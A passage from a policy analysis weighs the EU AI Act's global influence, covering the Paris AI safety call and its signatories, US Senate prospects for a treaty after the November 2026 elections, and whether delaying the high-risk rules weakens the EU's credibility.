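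The Paris call credits earlier work by the G7, the Seoul summit and the UN Security Council but does not mention the AI Act. However, it commits signatories to safety standards that the "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For companies selling in France or Finland, those should include the EU's rules, so the call could reinforce the Act. Bahrain, which is not a democracy, signed the same text as Norway. Fear of uncontrolled AI can evidently unite governments that would disagree about much of the Charter, so the EU may win more support by appealing to that fear than to its values.

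BetaKit reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that neither the US nor the Chinese government signed the declaration, nor did Google or Meta, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce its promises. Nearly all frontier developers are in the US and China, so an agreement without those two countries would depend on the companies' goodwill or on access to the signatories' markets.

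The EU renewed its campaign for a global agreement after the American elections on 3 November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, officials in Brussels hope a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

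Democrats will have a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and approving one takes two-thirds of the senators voting, normally 67. Congress could pass a domestic law instead, but if Trump vetoed it, both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Until January 2029, a binding agreement needs either Trump's consent or many Republicans willing to defy him. The new Congress can do more for the EU indirectly. If it passed one of the frontier bills, the US and the EU would have regulators with similar powers who could exchange test results without a treaty.

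The EU is still forming its own position on AI. National leaders first discussed AI in depth in Dublin in November and will discuss it again on 5 February 2027, The Brussels Times reports.

### Does softening the law cost the EU credibility?

A Carnegie Endowment commentary raised the objection in May 2025, when the EU was already moving from regulation towards innovation, asking whether the compromises might weaken the EU's credibility as a guardian of digital rights at home and abroad. The AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, has since made the question more pressing. Anton Leicht, a critic whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, also counts the repeated delays against the Act. He thinks that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that governments without such developers would do better to regulate how people use AI.

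Defenders can reply that the delay did not affect the duties on frontier models or the powers to enforce them. Those rules matter most to foreign governments worried about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and the EU is still the only one of Schwab's twenty jurisdictions with a binding duty to evaluate models. Waiting for the missing technical standards may also have protected the EU's reputation. Partners that prefer lighter regulation may find a more flexible EU easier to work with.

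The reply is convincing for safety but much less so for rights. The EU has postponed its rules on hiring, credit and other decisions in which an AI system can treat people unfairly, along with the fundamental rights impact assessment. It has kept to its timetable for the rules that most resemble California's and delayed those that differ most. A government that admires the Act for protecting job applicants will have no European results to study before 2028.

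Leicht's point about enforcement is harder to answer, because the Commission has yet to evaluate a frontier model or penalise a developer. In September von der Leyen invited the leading laboratories to Brussels to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. Such cooperation is sensible, but other governments can invite the same companies without an AI Act. To persuade them that the law is worth copying, the Commission would need to show that it had used its legal powers to change something or learn something new, such as a test result that a developer had not disclosed.
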